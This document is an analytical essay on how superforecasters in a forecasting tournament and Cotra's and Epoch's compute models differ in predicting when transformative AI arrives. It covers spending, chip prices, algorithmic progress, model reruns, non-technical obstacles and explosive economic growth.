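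Cotra's number was also new. Her 2020 report estimated only 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar for 2025, which is lower than the superforecasters' median. In August 2022, while the tournament was running, she raised it almost tenfold for three reasons. Nvidia's A100, which did two to three times as much computation per dollar, was replacing her reference chip, the V100. Her original estimate had used rental prices that big companies don't pay. And developers had learned to run their chips at about half of their theoretical speed, up from a third.

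The superforecasters' figure had a simpler problem, which was bad data. Team 337 admitted that "five out of eight team forecasters used faulty data". The question's description linked to a Wikipedia article on the price of computing, and many forecasters took their baseline from it without checking other sources. The article was out of date, and even after an update it left out dedicated AI hardware such as Nvidia's H100. As a result, these forecasters predicted future prices worse than those manufacturers had already achieved. The team thought the difference in data fully explained why its members disagreed so widely about 2024, which should have needed only a small extrapolation. It concluded that its own forecast was faulty for every date. Team 344 also complained of erroneous inputs and of how few people had answered.

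Epoch estimated that the best chip available by early 2023 provided 4.2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per dollar. That was six times the superforecasters' median forecast for the end of 2024 and nearly three times the top of their range. Cotra's figure was also too low, but only slightly.

The bad data explains the forecasters' starting price better than the slow improvement they expected afterwards. They expected the price of compute to halve every 4.1 years, which would make it about 81 times cheaper between 2024 and 2050. With the correct starting price and the same 2050 forecast, it would become only about 13 times cheaper, halving every seven years. But if they had known the correct starting price, they would probably have changed their 2050 forecast too, so the rate they expected probably came from their reasons for predicting a slowdown.

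Team 336 put the historical trend at a tenfold improvement in FLOP per dollar every ten years, so the price of computation halves every three years. The median forecast is slower because many forecasters thought the trend would weaken. Several teams cited the decline of Moore's law, the long-running pattern in which the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Team 341 cited an industry roadmap that lists the engineering obstacles ahead, and argued that progress gets harder once the easy gains are gone. Team 340's case for high prices was that manufacturing would reach physical limits with no new technology ready to take over. Team 339 suggested that designers might improve a chip's memory instead of its raw speed, as Apple had done with its M1 processor, and that FLOP per dollar would then stop measuring progress. It also mentioned the rare minerals that chips need.

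Teams 336 and 339 worried about Taiwan, which makes most of the world's advanced chips. War there could raise prices, and Team 339 thought moving production to the United States could take decades. But an unlikely war should raise the top of a forecaster's price range much more than the median. Team 337 made this point about global catastrophes, the worst of which might return people to mechanical computing or pen and paper. Its members thought such events had about a 5% chance and should therefore affect only the most extreme forecasts.

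Cotra knew most of these arguments. She agreed that the slower trend of 2008–2018 was probably more informative than older data and probably reflected diminishing returns. But she thought it wrong to extend one slow decade over a period several times as long, when the faster trend had continued through more than one change of technology. She also expected a one-off sixfold gain from adapting chips to AI, about threefold from reducing the overhead of moving data and twofold from using less precise numbers. The XPT question did not cover gains of this kind. Her long-run forecast relied on new kinds of hardware, such as optical computing. Several teams mentioned the same technologies but gave them less weight.

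Prices have since fallen at least as fast as the old trend. Epoch's data on leading chips show cost-effectiveness improving by about 0.1 orders of magnitude a year, which halves the price of computation every three years. Crox's 2025 report card on Davidson's model gives a faster rate of 35–60% a year, which halves the price every 1.5 to 2.3 years. This favours Cotra so far, but it is much weaker evidence about the 2040s, when physical limits would matter most and when Cotra herself considered her forecast unreliable.

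### Algorithms, where they were faster than Cotra

Question 48 asked how much more efficiently researchers would train a classifier on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, compared with AlexNet, the program that set the standard in 2012. By 2019 the gain was 44-fold. Team 340 extended this trend to get a 382-fold gain by 2024 and a 9,768-fold gain by 2030.

Like Cotra, the superforecasters expected progress to slow. Their median had the requirement halving every 1.6 years, which gives about a 13-fold gain between 2024 and 2030, compared with 26-fold on the historical trend. Their forecast was faster than Cotra's only because she had lengthened the same historical halving time even more. FRI estimated that she had multiplied it by about 1.7. When FRI applied the same factor to the superforecasters' answer, it rose to 2.7 years, which is within her range of 2 to 3.5, so the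 two sides hardly disagreed on this input.

The arguments for a slowdown were mostly about ImageNet. Team 341 checked the public page where researchers could submit more efficient classifiers and found no submissions. Team 340 thought that developers were concentrating on enormous models instead of efficient ones, and that learning to classify images well might require a minimum amount of computation. Team 337 thought a 44-fold gain was the sort of growth that usually reverts to the mean. Team 339 looked for a base rate, found that stagnation and continued growth seemed equally plausible, and concluded that nobody seemed to know which to expect.

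Algorithms have improved much faster than either side forecast. A December 2022 analysis by Epoch AI found that the compute needed for a given result in image recognition had been halving about every nine months. The forecasting question was about this kind of narrow task, and the estimate is well outside the superforecasters' 90% range. For recent language models, Epoch AI reports that better training techniques and data cut the cost of development by about two-thirds each year, halving it every seven or eight months.

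According to Astral Codex Ten, Cotra's adjustment went wrong because she assumed that algorithmic progress would be slower on a harder problem. Later research showed that the measured speed of this progress can differ tenfold between tasks. It is slow where researchers have already found the easy gains, as with matching AlexNet, and fast on hard problems with much room left to improve. A reviewer of FRI's comparison suggested that her estimate may also be too low because measuring savings on existing benchmarks misses improvements that let models do something entirely new.

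Team 341 also recorded the argument that efficiency would become more important for further gains in accuracy as models grew and ran up against the limits of available compute. That argument now looks right. Companies that pay hundreds of millions of dollars for a training run have a strong incentive to make it more efficient, even if no one updates the public ImageNet table.

### Who was closer?

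Hadshar published her own view of the comparison she had written with FRI. She thought Cotra would be more accurate on the level and growth of both spending and price-performance, and the superforecasters on algorithms. She drafted this assessment in early 2023 by weighing the arguments on both sides, without doing new research, and disclosed that she worked with FRI. She guessed that there would be a $650 million training run by 2025, that spending would then double every three years, and that better algorithms would halve the compute required every 1.3 to 2.3 years.

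She did not accept all of Cotra's reasoning about money. She treated the assumption that developers would clearly see a transformative model within reach as an upper bound. She treated the comparison with Apollo the same way, because governments might never get involved. She sided with Cotra on the growth of spending largely because the superforecasters' near-term numbers were already so wrong that she gave their later ones little weight. Data since then support her ranking on all five numbers, though her $650 million figure was too high and she expected slower algorithmic progress than actually occurred.

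In the superforecasters' defence, they made their forecasts before ChatGPT came out and before anyone outside OpenAI had solid information about GPT-4. But Cotra had made her spending forecast two years earlier, with less evidence. The superforecasters' median forecast for the cost of the largest training run in 2050 was less than a third of the $1 billion that Microsoft had invested in OpenAI in 2019.

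In Alexander's account of Crox's report card, Cotra and Davidson came close on spending and FLOP per dollar, but they left out the growing length of training runs and badly underestimated algorithmic progress, forecasting 30% a year when it was about 200%. The superforecasters therefore rejected Cotra's numbers on the two inputs she forecast fairly well. They were more optimistic than she was about algorithms, her worst forecast, but their rate still works out at only about 54% a year.

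The correction to algorithms is only part of the reason Crox got a date of 2030 from Davidson's model. The new growth rates moved the model's date from 2040 to late 2034. The date moved the rest of the way to 2030 because he estimated that AI systems could already automate a few per cent of AI research, which reduced the compute he thought full automation would need.

Cotra's spending forecast may also prove too low. She expected the cost of the largest training run to double every two to two and a half years after 2025. If the actual cost keeps doubling every year from about $400 million in mid-2026, it will exceed her forecast around 2030.

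Together, the superforecasters' three growth rates imply that effective compute roughly doubles each year, whereas Alexander reports 10.7-fold annual growth from Epoch's data. Algorithms provide more than 60% of that doubling, measured in orders of magnitude, but Cotra's model caps their total gain. After algorithms reach the cap, only higher spending and cheaper chips can add compute, and at the superforecasters' rates, the two together take almost three years to double it.

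## What happens when their numbers are put into the compute models?

FRI reran both compute models with the superforecasters' slow forecasts for spending and chips to see how much of the disagreement came from those forecasts. Both models then produced later dates for transformative AI, but not as late as those the superforecasters gave when FRI asked them directly.

### The biological anchors model with their inputs

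FRI changed five numbers in Cotra's public spreadsheet: the cost of the largest training run in 2025, the time that cost takes to double, FLOP per dollar in 2025, the time the price of compute takes to halve, and the time algorithmic progress takes to halve the compute requirement. *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* stresses that FRI kept Cotra's training requirements distribution because no tournament question had asked about it. FRI also kept her limits on spending, chip prices and algorithmic gains.

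The table shows the resulting probability that enough compute is affordable by each year.

| Inputs | 2030 | 2050 | 2100 | Median date for TAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra's | 8% | 46% | 78% | 2050 |
| Superforecasters' medians | 3% | 20% | 60% | about 2090 |
| Superforecasters' fastest | 6% | 32% | 71% | about 2065 |
| Superforecasters' slowest | 1% | 7% | 31% | after 2100 |

FRI built the fastest case from the group's median 5th-percentile forecast for chip prices and its median 95th-percentile forecasts for spending and algorithms, and the slowest case from the opposite percentiles. It treats the range between them as a 90% confidence interval, which is right only if the three inputs move together. If they vary independently, all three will rarely reach their extremes at once, and the interval should be narrower.

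Even the superforecasters' fastest inputs gave lower probabilities than Cotra's. The experts' fastest inputs gave 51% by 2050, the only XPT result above hers. The experts' forecasts were generally about a factor of ten closer to Cotra's than the superforecasters' were, but their other results were similar to the superforecasters'. A tenfold difference is only 3.3 doublings, small compared with the thirteen orders of magnitude between Cotra's lowest and highest anchors.

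Each input is a single number, so all the spread in dates within a run comes from the training requirements distribution. Astral Codex Ten quotes Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, who thought this made Cotra's model overconfident.

FRI published two medians for the same calculation. *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* gives about 2090, while Hadshar's post on AI timelines, published three days earlier, gives about 2080. The 2090 figure fits the model's output better, because the probability is about 35% in 2070 and 60% in 2100, and a straight line between those points crosses 50% in 2088.

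### Counting doublings

Because the three factors of effective compute multiply, their doublings can be added up, which shows where the delay comes from.

In 2025 the superforecasters' version of the model starts about 7 doublings of compute behind Cotra's. Their spending is lower by a factor of 29 (4.8 doublings) and their FLOP per dollar by a factor of 5.4 (2.4 doublings). FRI used the superforecasters' forecasts for the end of 2024 as the 2025 values, but another year of growth in spending and FLOP per dollar at their rates would narrow the gap by only about a third of a doubling.

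Over the next ten years the two versions grow at fairly similar rates.

| Source of growth | Superforecasters, doublings in ten years | Cotra, doublings in ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Spending | 1.2 | 4 |
| FLOP per dollar | 2.4 | 4 |
| Algorithms | 6.3 | 2.9 to 5 |
| Total | 9.9 | 10.9 to 13 |

The superforecasters predicted fast algorithmic progress, which almost makes up for the slow growth in spending they predicted. If these rates continued indefinitely, their dates would be later mostly because they start 7 doublings behind, a gap that would take about seven years to close.

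Cotra's model prevents this by limiting how far better algorithms can reduce the compute requirement from its 2020 level. The limit is about a hundredfold for the lifetime and short-horizon anchors, a thousandfold for the genome and medium-horizon anchors, and more for the other two. A thousandfold reduction is 10 doublings of efficiency, which take 16 years at the superforecasters' rate of algorithmic progress and 20 at Cotra's. After that, the superforecasters' faster algorithmic progress no longer helps, and their timeline depends on the two inputs where their forecasts are slowest.

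The other ceilings affect only Cotra's version. In it, spending reaches 1% of the largest economy's GDP in the late 2040s, and chips reach the model's maximum of 10²⁴ FLOP per dollar in about 2070. At the superforecasters' rates, chips would still be short of that maximum in 2100, and the largest run would cost about $17 billion, which Cotra's version reaches in the mid-2030s.

The next table combines these effects for the medium-horizon anchor, which has the largest weight. It simplifies the model by stopping growth abruptly at each ceiling, counts all 10 algorithmic doublings from 2025, and assumes an American GDP of $21 trillion in 2020 that grows 3% a year.

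| Year | Doublings since 2025, superforecasters | Doublings since 2025, Cotra | Cotra's total lead in doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 0 | 0 | 7 |
| 2035 | 10 | 13 | 10 |
| 2050 | 19 | 29 | 17 |
| 2070 | 26 | 38 | 19 |
| 2100 | 37 | 39 | 9 |

Cotra's lead is largest around 2070 and then shrinks, because by then her inputs have almost stopped growing. This is why the two versions' probabilities differ by 26 percentage points in 2050 but only 18 in 2100.

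### Which input mattered most

FRI found that the biggest cause of the difference was the growth of spending, followed by the rate at which chip prices fall. The same simplified calculation also gives this order. The medium-horizon anchor requires 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP with 2020 methods. The calculation reaches that amount in about 2043 with Cotra's inputs and in about 2081 with the superforecasters'. The table shows how the superforecasters' date changes after swapping in one of Cotra's inputs at a time.

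| Input taken from Cotra | Year the anchor becomes affordable |
|---|---|
| None | 2081 |
| Growth of spending | 2056 |
| Rate at which chip prices fall | 2064 |
| Cost of the largest run in 2025 | 2067 |
| FLOP per dollar in 2025 | 2074 |
| Rate of algorithmic progress | 2081 |
| All five | 2043 |

The rate of algorithmic progress makes no difference here, because at either rate the gains reach their ceiling long before 2081. But without the ceiling, the superforecasters' inputs would reach the anchor in about 2056. FRI also ran the full model with Cotra's adjustment applied to the superforecasters' algorithmic progress, and the results hardly changed.

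The compute requirement affects the date more than any of the five inputs. With the superforecasters' inputs, transformative AI would become affordable in about 2034 if it required the lifetime anchor's 10²⁸ FLOP, but not until about 2104 if it required the long-horizon anchor's 10³⁸ FLOP. FRI also warns that the superforecasters' inputs are consistent with very early dates if the requirement is low enough.

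### The Direct Approach model with their inputs

FRI could replace fewer inputs in Epoch's Direct Approach model. It changed the cost of the largest current run, the growth of spending and the rate of algorithmic progress. It again left the compute requirement unchanged. It also left chip prices unchanged, because the model's input includes gains from specialised hardware, which the XPT question didn't cover. The inputs and results below come from a third post that Hadshar wrote with FRI.

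| | Epoch's defaults | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest run | $60 million | $35 million | $60 million |
| Growth of spending per year | 34–91% | 6.4–11% | 5.7–19.5% |
| Algorithmic gain per year (orders of magnitude) | 0.21–0.65 | 0.09–0.20 | 0.15–0.23 |
| Median year for TAI | 2036 | 2065 | 2052 |
| TAI by 2050 | 70% | 38% | 49% |
| TAI by 2070 | 76% | 53% | 65% |
| TAI by 2100 | 80% | 66% | 74% |

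The ranges in the table are 80% intervals for Epoch and 90% intervals for the XPT groups. The model draws a random value for each input from its range, checks whether compute exceeds the requirement in each year, and repeats this many times. Runs with the same settings therefore give slightly different answers, so FRI averaged five runs. Across about 50 runs, FRI discarded three that gave a median after 2100, which FRI and Epoch's staff attributed to a glitch.

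Spending growth was again the input that mattered most. This time algorithmic progress was a close second, while the cost of the current largest run had very little effect. Algorithms probably matter more here because Epoch sets a higher and softer ceiling. In the simulation that Epoch AI describes, a quantity that would have grown to *v* without a limit *l* grows instead to

*l* × (1 − e^(−*v*/*l*))

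This is close to *v* when *v* is much smaller than *l*, and about 63% of the limit when *v* equals *l*. The median limit on algorithmic gains is about five orders of magnitude, compared with three for Cotra's medium-horizon anchor. Even at 0.2 orders of magnitude a year, the top of the superforecasters' range, algorithms would take 26 years to gain as much as the median limit, so a slower rate would still reduce algorithmic gains decades from now.

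With much the same forecasts as inputs, the superforecasters' median is 2065 in Epoch's model and about 2090 in the other. That 25-year difference must come mainly from what FRI left unchanged, which is the requirement, the ceilings and, in Epoch's case, the chips. In Epoch's simulation, specialised hardware alone typically improves chips tenfold per decade, equivalent to the price of compute halving every three years. The superforecasters expected the price to halve every 4.1 years from all causes together. If FRI had been able to use their chip forecast in Epoch's model, the median would probably have been later than 2065.

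Epoch has since moved its own defaults the other way. In October 2023 it raised its estimates of growth in spending and algorithms, and the published model now has a median of 2029.

### Two probabilities for one result

With the superforecasters' inputs, Hadshar's tables for the Direct Approach model give a 53% probability of transformative AI by 2070, but the list of caveats gives 35%. For the experts, the figures are 65% and 46%. The tables must be right, because a median of 2065 means the probability reaches 50% by then. FRI repeated the calculation with only the superforecasters who took the closing survey and got 54%.

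The lower figures may be left over from an earlier version of the model. On 31 July 2023 Epoch reduced the compute requirement because its method gives an upper bound. It scaled each possible requirement's distance from 10²⁵ FLOP, in orders of magnitude, to five-sevenths of its previous value, so 10³² became 10³⁰. A lower requirement raises the probability of transformative AI, so figures from before the change would be lower.

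Other details in the post suggest that FRI updated only part of it. One table gives Epoch's range for algorithmic progress as 0.35–0.75, the default before that date, while the other tables give the newer 0.21–0.65. FRI also writes that the experts' range doesn't overlap with Epoch's, which is true of the old range but not the new one, because the experts' range goes up to 0.23.

### How much of the gap do the inputs explain?

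The table compares the models' probabilities for 2070 with the 13% that the median superforecaster gave AGI in the closing survey. FRI doesn't report Cotra's original figure for 2070, so the 59% is a linear interpolation between 2050 and 2100.

| Probability by 2070 | Biological anchors | Direct Approach |
|---|---|---|
| Model with its original inputs | about 59% | 76% |
| Model with the superforecasters' inputs | 35% | 53% |
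| AGI, as superforecasters answered in the survey | 13% | 13% |
| Points explained by the inputs | 24 | 23 |
| Points left over | 22 | 40 |

The inputs explain about half of the gap in one model and a little over a third in the other. These shares depend on the order of the steps, because slowing the inputs lowers the forecast by fewer points for someone who has already rejected most of the requirements distribution.

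More pessimism about the inputs would not close the gap. With the slowest inputs, Cotra's model gave 7% by 2050 and 31% by 2100, or about 17% by 2070 by linear interpolation. Even a forecaster who took the most pessimistic view the group thought reasonable on spending, chips and algorithms all at once would have ended up slightly above 13%.

### Doubting the requirement, or waiting for a breakthrough

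The rest may be because the superforecasters thought transformative AI needed more compute than Cotra did. At their rates, the largest run would cost about $1.4 billion and use about 2 × 10³⁰ FLOP in 2070, and would use about 4 × 10³³ FLOP in 2100. The next table compares these amounts of compute with the requirement for each anchor after the full gain from better algorithms. The weights come from Epoch AI's summary of Cotra's report.

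| Anchor | Weight | Median requirement after the full algorithmic gain (FLOP) | Affordable by 2070? | Affordable by 2100? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 5% | 10²⁶ | Yes | Yes |
| Short horizon | 15% | 3 × 10²⁹ | Yes | Yes |
| Genome | 10% | 3 × 10³⁰ | Almost | Yes |
| Medium horizon | 30% | 3 × 10³¹ | No | Yes |
| Long horizon | 20% | 10³⁴ | No | Almost |
| Evolution | 10% | 10³⁶ | No | No |

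The anchors affordable by 2100 have a total weight of 60%, which matches the model's output for that year. Those affordable by 2070 total 20%, but the model gives 35% because each anchor is a wide distribution, and the lower parts of the genome and medium-horizon distributions are affordable by then even though their medians are not.

A superforecaster who doesn't believe that training on short examples can produce general ability could move the short-horizon anchor's weight to amounts of compute that stay out of reach. That would take at most 15 points off the 35%, leaving at least 20%. To get down to 13%, they would also have to doubt the lower compute estimates in the other distributions. They would have to doubt much more in the Direct Approach model, whose compute requirement gives 53%.

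Forecasters who think AGI needs a breakthrough can accept Cotra's requirement and still reach 13%. They would multiply the 35% by the chance that the need for a breakthrough doesn't prevent AGI by 2070, which would have to be about 37%. They would get 37% if they were certain that a breakthrough is necessary and gave it about a 1% chance of coming in each year after 2022. That rate is within the range Davidson takes from ambitious technologies, 1/300 to 1/50 in the first year. They would also get 37% if they gave a 70% chance that a breakthrough is necessary and a 10% chance that it comes by 2070. A forecaster who started from the Direct Approach model's 53% and was certain that a breakthrough is necessary would have to put its chance as low as about 0.6% per year to reach 13%.

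None of these beliefs is extreme, and several teams described something like them in their rationales. But a higher requirement and a missing breakthrough would both lower the probability for 2070, so we can't tell from the 13% figure which one the superforecasters had in mind. Based on their comments during the tournament, FRI thinks they were unlikely to accept the assumptions of either model.

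### Were the models and the survey asking about the same thing?

The models estimate when transformative AI becomes affordable, while the survey question was whether AGI will exist. AI can be transformative in Cotra's sense by complementing human workers, but the survey's AGI has to replace them cheaply and fully. A forecaster could therefore reasonably give AGI a lower probability. However, the survey also counted any equally profound transformation as AGI, which brings its definition close to Cotra's comparison with the Industrial Revolution. The wording probably explains some, but not most, of the 22 points.

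Another possibility is a delay between being able to afford the compute and building the AI. Cotra used the model's output as a rough estimate of the chance of transformative AI for dates 10 to 50 years ahead, a range that includes 2070. On her view, there is no reason to cut the 35% by much, though a superforecaster who expected long delays in testing or regulation might disagree.

The unpaid survey also drew on different people, since most of the superforecasters who answered it had not forecast the inputs. FRI reran Cotra's model using only the forecasts of superforecasters who had also taken the survey, and got the same 35% by 2070 and 60% by 2100. It didn't report how those 29 to 31 people answered the survey's AGI question, so their median may have been higher than 13%.

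The gap may depend on how FRI asked about AGI. On the tournament's Bostrom question, the superforecasters gave 20.5% by 2050 and 74.8% by 2100, not far from the 20% and 60% that Cotra's biological anchors model gives with their inputs. The interpolated figure of about 42% by 2070 lies between the two models' results. If those answers represent what the superforecasters believed, there is no gap with Cotra's model, and only 11 of the 40 points remain with the Direct Approach model. Hadshar notes the similarity but thinks the questions differ too much to support a firm conclusion. The match could also be a coincidence, if doubts about scaling lowered the Bostrom figures and a less demanding idea of AGI raised them.

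FRI's method adds some uncertainty. FRI put the group's median for each input into the models, and that combination may not match any individual forecaster's. Running the models on each forecaster's own inputs and taking the median of the results might have given a different answer. FRI also extended growth rates from 2024–2050 (2024–2030 for algorithms) to 2100.

The 24 points in the biological anchors comparison therefore show how much the superforecasters' inputs would change the forecast of someone who accepts Cotra's model. They don't show how much slow spending and expensive chips influenced the superforecasters' own forecasts. A forecaster who doubted that compute was the obstacle might have answered 13% whatever they expected training runs to cost.

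## What obstacles did they expect outside the laboratory?

Compute-based models treat the year when somebody can afford to train transformative AI as roughly the year it arrives. Some teams in the tournament doubted that the two would coincide. In their rationales, they mentioned laws, wars and catastrophes that could stop developers from building AI they could afford, and details of the questions that could keep a capable system from counting. Another obstacle, between AGI and a surge in world output, shows up clearly in the numbers from the closing survey but hardly at all in the rationales.

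The table sorts the obstacles that Hadshar quotes by what they would block. The last column gives the question a team was answering.

| What it would block | Obstacle | Team | Question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building the AI | Legislation or public pushback | 336 | Compute in the largest training run |
| | Deliberate slowing of progress | 344 | Advanced AI |
| | War | 339 | Bostrom |
| | A global catastrophe or human extinction | 338, 343, 344 | Advanced AI, Bostrom |
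| | Attacks on AI systems | 341 | Catastrophes caused by AI |
| | Interference by whoever runs the simulation we may live in | 336 | Bostrom |
| A "yes" to the question | Nobody builds or tests a system with the four abilities | 336, 338 | Advanced AI |
| | AGI changes the world so much that nobody can run the tests | 343 | Advanced AI |
| | Bostrom remains unconvinced | 343 | Bostrom |

Most of these obstacles get only a sentence or two, and no quoted rationale estimates how many years any of them would add.

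### Laws, wars and attacks

Team 336 expected laws or pushback "if fears mount about possible threat to humanity". It was writing about how much compute the largest training run would use, so its argument is more about a limit on compute than a date for AGI. Team 344 gave deliberate slowing as a reason for a later date but did not say who would do it.

Unless it slows the improvement of chips and algorithms, a temporary law delays AGI only if it is still in force when training becomes affordable. A ban from 2030 to 2040 would therefore make little difference to the forecast of someone who expects the compute to become affordable in 2060. Forecasters with late dates have less reason than others to worry about regulation in the near future, but a lasting ban would still matter to them.

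With the superforecasters' inputs, the biological anchors model gives a 13% chance, by linear interpolation, that the compute for AGI is affordable by about 2042. The median superforecaster gave a 13% chance of AGI by 2070. If delay alone explained the difference, AGI would have to arrive about 28 years after somebody could afford the compute, far longer than the near-term delays Cotra had in mind.

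A 28-year delay is hard to defend. At the superforecasters' own rate, computation would become about 100 times cheaper between 2042 and 2070, so many organisations could by then afford a training run that only the richest company could afford in 2042. Governments would have to restrain all of them, in every country with enough chips. A forecaster would need to think a ban lasting that long was likely, not just possible, and none of the quoted rationales includes that claim.

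Team 339 noted that war might halt AI progress or start an arms race that speeds it up. Unless forecasters have reason to think one effect is stronger, the possibility of war should widen their range of dates but leave the median about where it was.

Catastrophes can only delay AI, but the risk of one has little effect on the median forecast. Team 338 reported that the highest forecast on the advanced AI question was "never", because the chance of human extinction at distant dates was above 5%. If there is a 5% chance that something ends AI research for good, the chance of AI reaches 50% only when it would have been 52.6% without that risk. On the Bostrom question, the superforecasters' probability rises by about 1.1 percentage points a year after 2050, so the extra 2.6 points delay the median by two to three years. The same risk moves the 95th percentile from some distant year to never.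 Catastrophes may therefore help explain why the superforecasters' range for advanced AI runs as late as 2120, but not why its midpoint is 2060.

A forecaster on Team 344 who expected AGI early wrote that the most likely reason for Bostrom not to have affirmed AGI by 2050 would be a disaster unrelated to AI that set humanity back by years or decades. The forecaster gave probabilities of 55% by 2030 and 100% by 2050, though 100% leaves no room for such a disaster.

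Team 341 made the most unusual argument, that evolutionary theory and the history of attacks on computer systems both imply that attackers will slow the development of AGI and sometimes reverse it. The attackers it listed include states, protesters, criminals and cryptocurrency miners who want the processors. They could poison the training data, sabotage a server farm, or exploit the slow reactions of a system spread over many machines. Decades of such attacks have not stopped computer networks from spreading, so the historical record seems to be better evidence for extra costs than for long delays.

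### When a capable system would not count

The advanced AI question asks for a system that is "publicly known of", so a system that a laboratory kept secret would not count. Team 338 added that researchers might follow funding or academic fashion to other problems and choose a different game from *Montezuma's Revenge*, so the question might never resolve. Team 343 suggested that AGI might cause changes so radical, including human extinction, that nobody could run the tests.

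These are reasons to expect the question to resolve later than the technology arrives. They can't explain why the superforecasters thought AGI unlikely by 2070, because the survey's question on AGI had no such tests. They also don't obviously explain the 14-year gap between superforecasters and experts, because both groups answered the same question. They would explain it only if the superforecasters took the question's exact requirements more seriously. That is plausible for people whose reputation depends on how questions resolve, but the rationales don't show it.

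Team 343 also listed "Nick Bostrom Convincing" among the things that could go wrong. Bostrom, born in 1973, would be 127 in 2100. Yet the superforecasters' probability that he will have affirmed AGI is 54 points higher for 2100 than for 2050. They seem to have read the question as mostly about whether AGI would exist, in which case doubts about Bostrom's opinion or lifespan did not lower their answer much.

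### The growth question

The tournament's question about growth by 2100 requires output to be 15% above its earlier peak, so a recovery from a war or a slump would not count. The median probability was 19% among all experts who answered and 2.75% among superforecasters. The superforecasters' median is roughly a 3% chance over 78 years, which amounts to expecting such growth in about one year out of 2,600.

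Very little is recorded about their reasons on this point. Hadshar quotes rationales written for six of the tournament's questions, and the growth question isn't one of them. She quotes nothing about how quickly businesses would adopt AI or what would limit growth once they had. Legislation comes up, but as a limit on training runs. Economists have made many arguments that would fit a forecast of 2.75%, but the superforecasters may not have had them in mind.

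The nearest evidence about their reasoning comes from a later, smaller study described in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues. In April and May 2023 FRI brought together 11 people sceptical that AI would cause an existential catastrophe, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 who were worried that it would. The two groups gave almost the same probability that by 2100 AI would exceed human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant domains, with a median of 90% among the sceptics and 88% among the worried.

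Some sceptics argued that AI would also need strong physical abilities to have severe effects, and that a "long tail" of tasks would still require people. Rosenberg and colleagues found that the sceptics were somewhat anchored on the assumption that the world usually changes slowly. The median forecast for when AI would displace humans as the main force determining the future was 2450 among sceptics and 2045 among worried participants.

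This fits a forecast of AGI without a surge in output. But FRI chose these sceptics for their low estimates of the risk, and the discussion was about catastrophe rather than growth. The discussion is evidence of how some superforecasters thought in 2023, after GPT-4 came out, and can't replace the missing rationales.

### From 13% to 3.8%

In the closing survey, transformative AI meant the same 15% growth in world output. Superforecasters gave it a 3.8% chance by 2070 and gave AGI a 13% chance. If such growth could come only through AGI, its chance by 2070 given AGI by then is 3.8% divided by 13%, or 29%. If it could also come some other way, that chance is lower. So if the two forecasts are consistent, growth would not yet have reached 15% in at least 71% of the futures with AGI by 2070.

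| Group | AGI by 2070 | Explosive growth by 2070 | Growth given AGI, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 13% | 3.8% | 29% |
| All experts | 25% | 16% | 64% |
| Domain experts (AI) | 20% | 15% | 75% |

The superforecasters differed from the experts slightly more about the effect of AGI than about its arrival. If they had kept their own 13% for AGI but adopted the experts' 64% for explosive growth given AGI, they would have given explosive growth 8.3%. If they had adopted the experts' 25% for AGI but kept their own 29% for explosive growth given AGI, they would have given it 7.3%. Much of the gap on transformative AI therefore has nothing to do with compute. A superforecaster could accept every number in Cotra's model and still give the survey's version of transformative AI a low probability.

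The superforecasters gave only a 3% chance of growth above 15% by 2100. That allows 30 years after 2070 for AGI to take effect, so their forecasts can't be explained simply by AGI arriving shortly before 2070 and growth following later. They must have thought that output would probably not surge this century, or else answered the question about output without thinking much about AI.

The risk of human extinction from AI, which would end economic growth, doesn't explain it either. In the same survey, the median superforecaster put the chance of extinction by 2100 at only 1%, even if AGI arrived by 2070.

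The 29% deserves limited weight because it is a ratio of two medians, which can be very different from the typical forecaster's own ratio. For example, three forecasters might give AGI 5%, 13% and 60%, and explosive growth 3.8%, 1% and 50%. The medians would be 13% and 3.8%, as in the survey. But the forecasters' chances of explosive growth given AGI would be 76%, 8% and 83%, so two of the three would think it very likely once AGI exists.

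The survey's definition of AGI included equally profound changes outside the economy, so someone who expected AI to transform science, politics or war could count that as AGI without expecting any particular growth rate. Some respondents also contradicted themselves about growth by 2070 and by 2100, which suggests that they had not worked out how the questions fitted together. The drop from 13% to 3.8% is good evidence that the superforecasters saw a large step between AGI and explosive growth, but not a reliable measure of its size.

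### Would full automation make output surge?

Growth of 15% a year doubles output every five years, whereas growth of 3% takes 23 years to do it. Economists who take such rates seriously usually start from a production function, a formula for how much an economy makes from its inputs. The standard one is

*Y* = *A* × *K*^α × *L*^(1−α)

where *Y* is output, *K* is capital such as machines and buildings, *L* is labour, and *A* is the level of technology. The exponent α is often put at about one third. Doubling capital while labour stays the same then raises output by only 26%, because each worker has more machines than they can use well. An economy can build more machines by investing, but it can't build more workers.

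If AI and robots could do everything workers do, it could. Labour would become another kind of capital, and doubling *K* would double output. The formula reduces to *Y* = *AK*, and growth becomes

growth rate = *s* × *A* − δ

where *s* is the share of output invested and δ the share of capital that wears out each year. Suppose that an economy invests 25% of its output and loses 5% of its capital a year. If a dollar of capital produces 33 cents of output a year, the economy grows at about 3%. To grow at 15%, it needs 80 cents. The model therefore allows steady growth without more workers, but growth is explosive only if machines that replace workers earn back their cost quickly.

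Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, adds technology, which improves as more people and machines do research. He asks whether world output could grow by more than 30% a year by 2100, a higher threshold than the tournament's. Output per person in the richest countries has grown at a constant rate for 150 years, but growth in world output has sped up greatly over the last 10,000 years. He argues that for most of history labour, capital and technology all increased as output rose. More food meant more people, who had more ideas, which meant more food. This feedback ended when rising incomes stopped leading families to have more children. AI that can replace workers would restore it, because more output could again produce more labour.

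Whether to start from 150 years of growth data or 10,000 is another case of the reference class problem. A forecaster who starts from modern statistics finds no year with growth near 15%, so a 3% chance of such growth by 2100 looks reasonable. Over the longer record, growth rates have risen many times, which gives a forecaster less reason to think they won't rise again.

The main argument against a surge is that the sceptics' long tail of tasks will resist automation and limit total output. In the simplest case, AI does 90% of all work for free, people are still needed for the other 10%, and neither kind of work can replace the other. If everyone moves to the remaining tasks, the economy can do ten times as much of them, so output rises tenfold but no further.

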